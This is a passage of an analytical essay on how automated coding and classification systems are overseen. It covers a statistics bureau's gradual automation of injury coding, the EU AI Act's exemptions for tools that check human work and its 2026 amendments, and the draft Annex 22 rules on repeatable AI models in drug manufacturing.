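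New situations are a particular danger because a model can assign high confidence to cases unlike any in its training data. A model trained before 2020 might have confidently coded Covid cases as an older respiratory illness. For the 2020 survey, the bureau had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", whatever the model's confidence. The average share of codes that the model assigned fell from 85% to about 66%. Keyword filters are crude, and this one would miss a report that a nurse "caught the virus from a patient", but they are easy to use and don't depend on the model to flag unfamiliar cases. The bureau then added Covid cases to the training data, and the model assigned about 92% of codes in 2021 and 2022.

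The share fell again, to 81%, in 2023, when the bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification. The bureau had to translate the old training examples into the new codes, and some had no clear equivalent. The decline was limited to the codes that changed. The machine's share of nature-of-injury codes fell from 95% to 72%, while its share of occupation codes, which use a different classification, rose from 83% to 89%.

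The falling share of automated codes probably meant that the safeguard was working, because people took over more cases when the model had less reliable examples to learn from. A manager who wants savings may still see the drop as a failure. The drop also doesn't show the accuracy of the 81% of codes that were still automated. If the bureau had translated an old code into the wrong new one, the model could have learned the mistake and repeated it with high confidence.

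### Why the bureau automated

Accuracy and cost were both motives from the beginning. Measure's first paper gives the goal as improving "both the quality and efficiency of coding", and describes lower quality than human coding as a serious barrier to adoption where quality matters. The 25,000 hours of initial coding are about the work of 12 full-time employees, so the potential savings were real but modest for a national statistics agency.

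The evidence that consistency was a separate motive comes from a later presentation on the bureau's use of open-source software, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024). It says the bureau started because manual coding took a lot of time and resources and because people weren't coding consistently across regions. Two experts who coded the same description agreed only about 70% of the time. Measure treats such disagreement mainly as a sign of unclear categories. A "firefighter/paramedic", for example, could go under either of two occupation codes. A model that always picks the same one is more consistent than the experts, but isn't necessarily right.

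The bureau's behavior suggests that accuracy mattered at least as much as cost. It first used the software only to review codes that people had assigned, then expanded its use gradually over five years, and accepted more manual work in 2020 and 2023. An agency interested only in savings would have had little reason to do this. These documents don't show how much consistency mattered to the bureau beyond accuracy.

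The bureau automated coding partly for quality. People used to assign every code, and by 2022 they assigned about one in 12. Before reducing human coding this much, the bureau measured how often its people and its software were wrong, which Arkansas never did. Other organizations may not be as careful, since measurement is the bureau's business.

### The EU's lighter rules for systems that check people's work

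The European Union's AI Act is a useful test of whether a system's purpose should affect how much oversight it gets. It places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that organizations use for hiring, credit or public benefits. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Gaube and colleagues describe this duty as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place.

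Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category even though they work in these areas. A system can qualify if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, which appear in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. It may

- perform a narrow procedural task,
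- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete,
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

Recital 53, which explains the exemptions, gives examples. A tool that polishes the wording of a finished document improves completed human work. A tool that compares a teacher's grades with the teacher's earlier pattern and flags possible inconsistencies afterwards detects departures from past decisions.

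These exemptions depend on what a system does, not on why an organization bought it. A benefits office that replaces its caseworkers' judgment with an AI score can't get an exemption by explaining that it wants consistency, but it could get one for a tool that flags unusual decisions after caseworkers have made them. Any listed system that profiles people remains high-risk under the Act, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption.

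There is a good argument for regulating such checking tools lightly. A school that compares grades after the fact still has a teacher's judgment for every student, and it gains an easy way to notice inconsistencies. If the tool brought the full set of high-risk duties, the school might do without it, and inconsistent grades would go unexamined. The injury bureau similarly began by using its software to review people's codes, which was less risky than letting it assign them. Raposo (2026) goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in general.

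The main problem is that a tool which detects departures from past decisions treats those decisions as the standard. Suppose a teacher has marked one group of students too harshly for years and then starts to mark them fairly. The tool will flag the fair grades. If the teacher then goes back to the old pattern, the tool has made the grades more consistent but less accurate. The Act's condition of proper human review is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the reviewer asks whether the old pattern was right. A reviewer who checks only whether the new grades differ from the old ones will always agree with the tool.

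A tool's role can also grow. Within about eight years, the injury bureau's software went from reviewing codes assigned by people to assigning 92% of all codes itself. Injury statistics aren't on the Act's list, so this is only an analogy, but an exemption that suited a checking tool would no longer make sense once the tool decides most cases. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), classification depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, so a provider that gives a tool a new purpose should classify it again. The provider may not do so on time unless somebody notices that the purpose has changed.

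The draft guidelines deal with some of these risks. According to Addleshaw Goddard, they call for a narrow reading of all four conditions. Data Protection Report quotes a warning that a provider can't make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The warning is sensible, given how many errors people let through in experiments. Exempt systems must still appear in an EU database, though Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that their providers must now submit less information.

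### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of the high-risk duties applied yet in late 2026. The European Union had postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The duties for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and benefits, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's classification guidelines, published in May 2026, were a draft for consultation.

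The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component for AI built into regulated products. A system now counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. Systems that serve only for convenience, efficiency, automation or the non-safety side of quality control don't count. This reasonably avoids regulating a camera that checks whether labels are straight, but it also gives providers a reason to describe a system as quality control. Quality and safety can be hard to separate in a drug factory or a car plant, since a defect in a drug label, for example, may be a wrong dose.

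One change should make audits easier. An auditor checking whether a system treats an ethnic minority or people with a certain illness worse than others needs to know who belongs to these groups, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. A city could then, where strictly necessary, draw the 29 cases it needs from a group it couldn't otherwise identify.

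The most consistent systems may fall outside the EU AI Act. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, not every automated decision system does so. A hand-written flowchart like the Arkansas home-care formula, whose errors harmed hundreds of people, would probably not be covered. The Act's duty of human oversight would then not apply, though other laws might.

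### Draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing

European rules for drug factories may soon make repeatability a legal condition. PIC/S, an international body of drug inspectors, is working with the European Commission on *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the standards for good manufacturing practice. It covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, these applications should use only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input, and should not use large language models or other generative AI. In non-critical applications, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

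Repeatability makes a system easier to inspect. If a company tests a fixed model on 5,000 pictures of tablets, the inspector can run the same pictures again and should get the same 5,000 answers. Any difference means somebody has changed something. If a model's answers vary, one good test result could partly be luck.

But this only makes the test repeatable. It doesn't make the model correct, and the company can only estimate from a sample how well either kind of model will handle new pictures from next week's production. If a fixed model misses 2% of cracked tablets, a variable one misses 0.5%, and both do better than the human inspectors they would replace, the draft would still permit only the fixed model, even though it is the worse of the two.

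The draft requires more than repeatability, however. A company would have to know how well its existing process performs and show that the model does at least as well. It would have to divide its test data into relevant subgroups, such as sites or types of defect, with enough cases in each to give a reliable result. The correct answers should come from a dependable source, such as several independent experts or laboratory tests, and the people who train the model should not have access to the test data. Companies should consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. After launch, they would have to monitor its performance and check whether the incoming data still resemble what it was designed for. A company that did this properly would have had a good chance of noticing that its incident tool was rating a packaging site absent from its training data.

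Human review is partly a substitute for this testing. Where a person makes the final decision and the company has tested the model less, the draft calls for the company to keep records of the person's work and monitor their performance "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, staff may have to review every output. Bhandari thinks human review is the harder option, because most companies have more practice at testing software than at proving that their reviewers are consistent. It also failed at Bhandari's client, where staff approved every rating.

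Many companies objected to the ban on variable models. The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Summary notes meeting HMA EMA group focused AI industry stakeholders February 2026* (2026). GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many commenters wanted rules based on risk and intended use, with no outright ban on particular technologies. Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafters would have to decide whether to shift the focus from a model's repeatability to its impact on the product. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the ban and planned a workshop on it for the summer of 2026. The agency had hoped to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but it was still a draft in early November.

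A focus on impact would fit the evidence better, as long as the testing requirements stay. A factory could then use a variable model for a critical task if it ran the model several times on each test case, counted errors and disagreements, and sent the cases with mixed answers to a person. A fixed model would need more of its testing on unusual products and new sites, since rerunning it can't reveal its mistakes.
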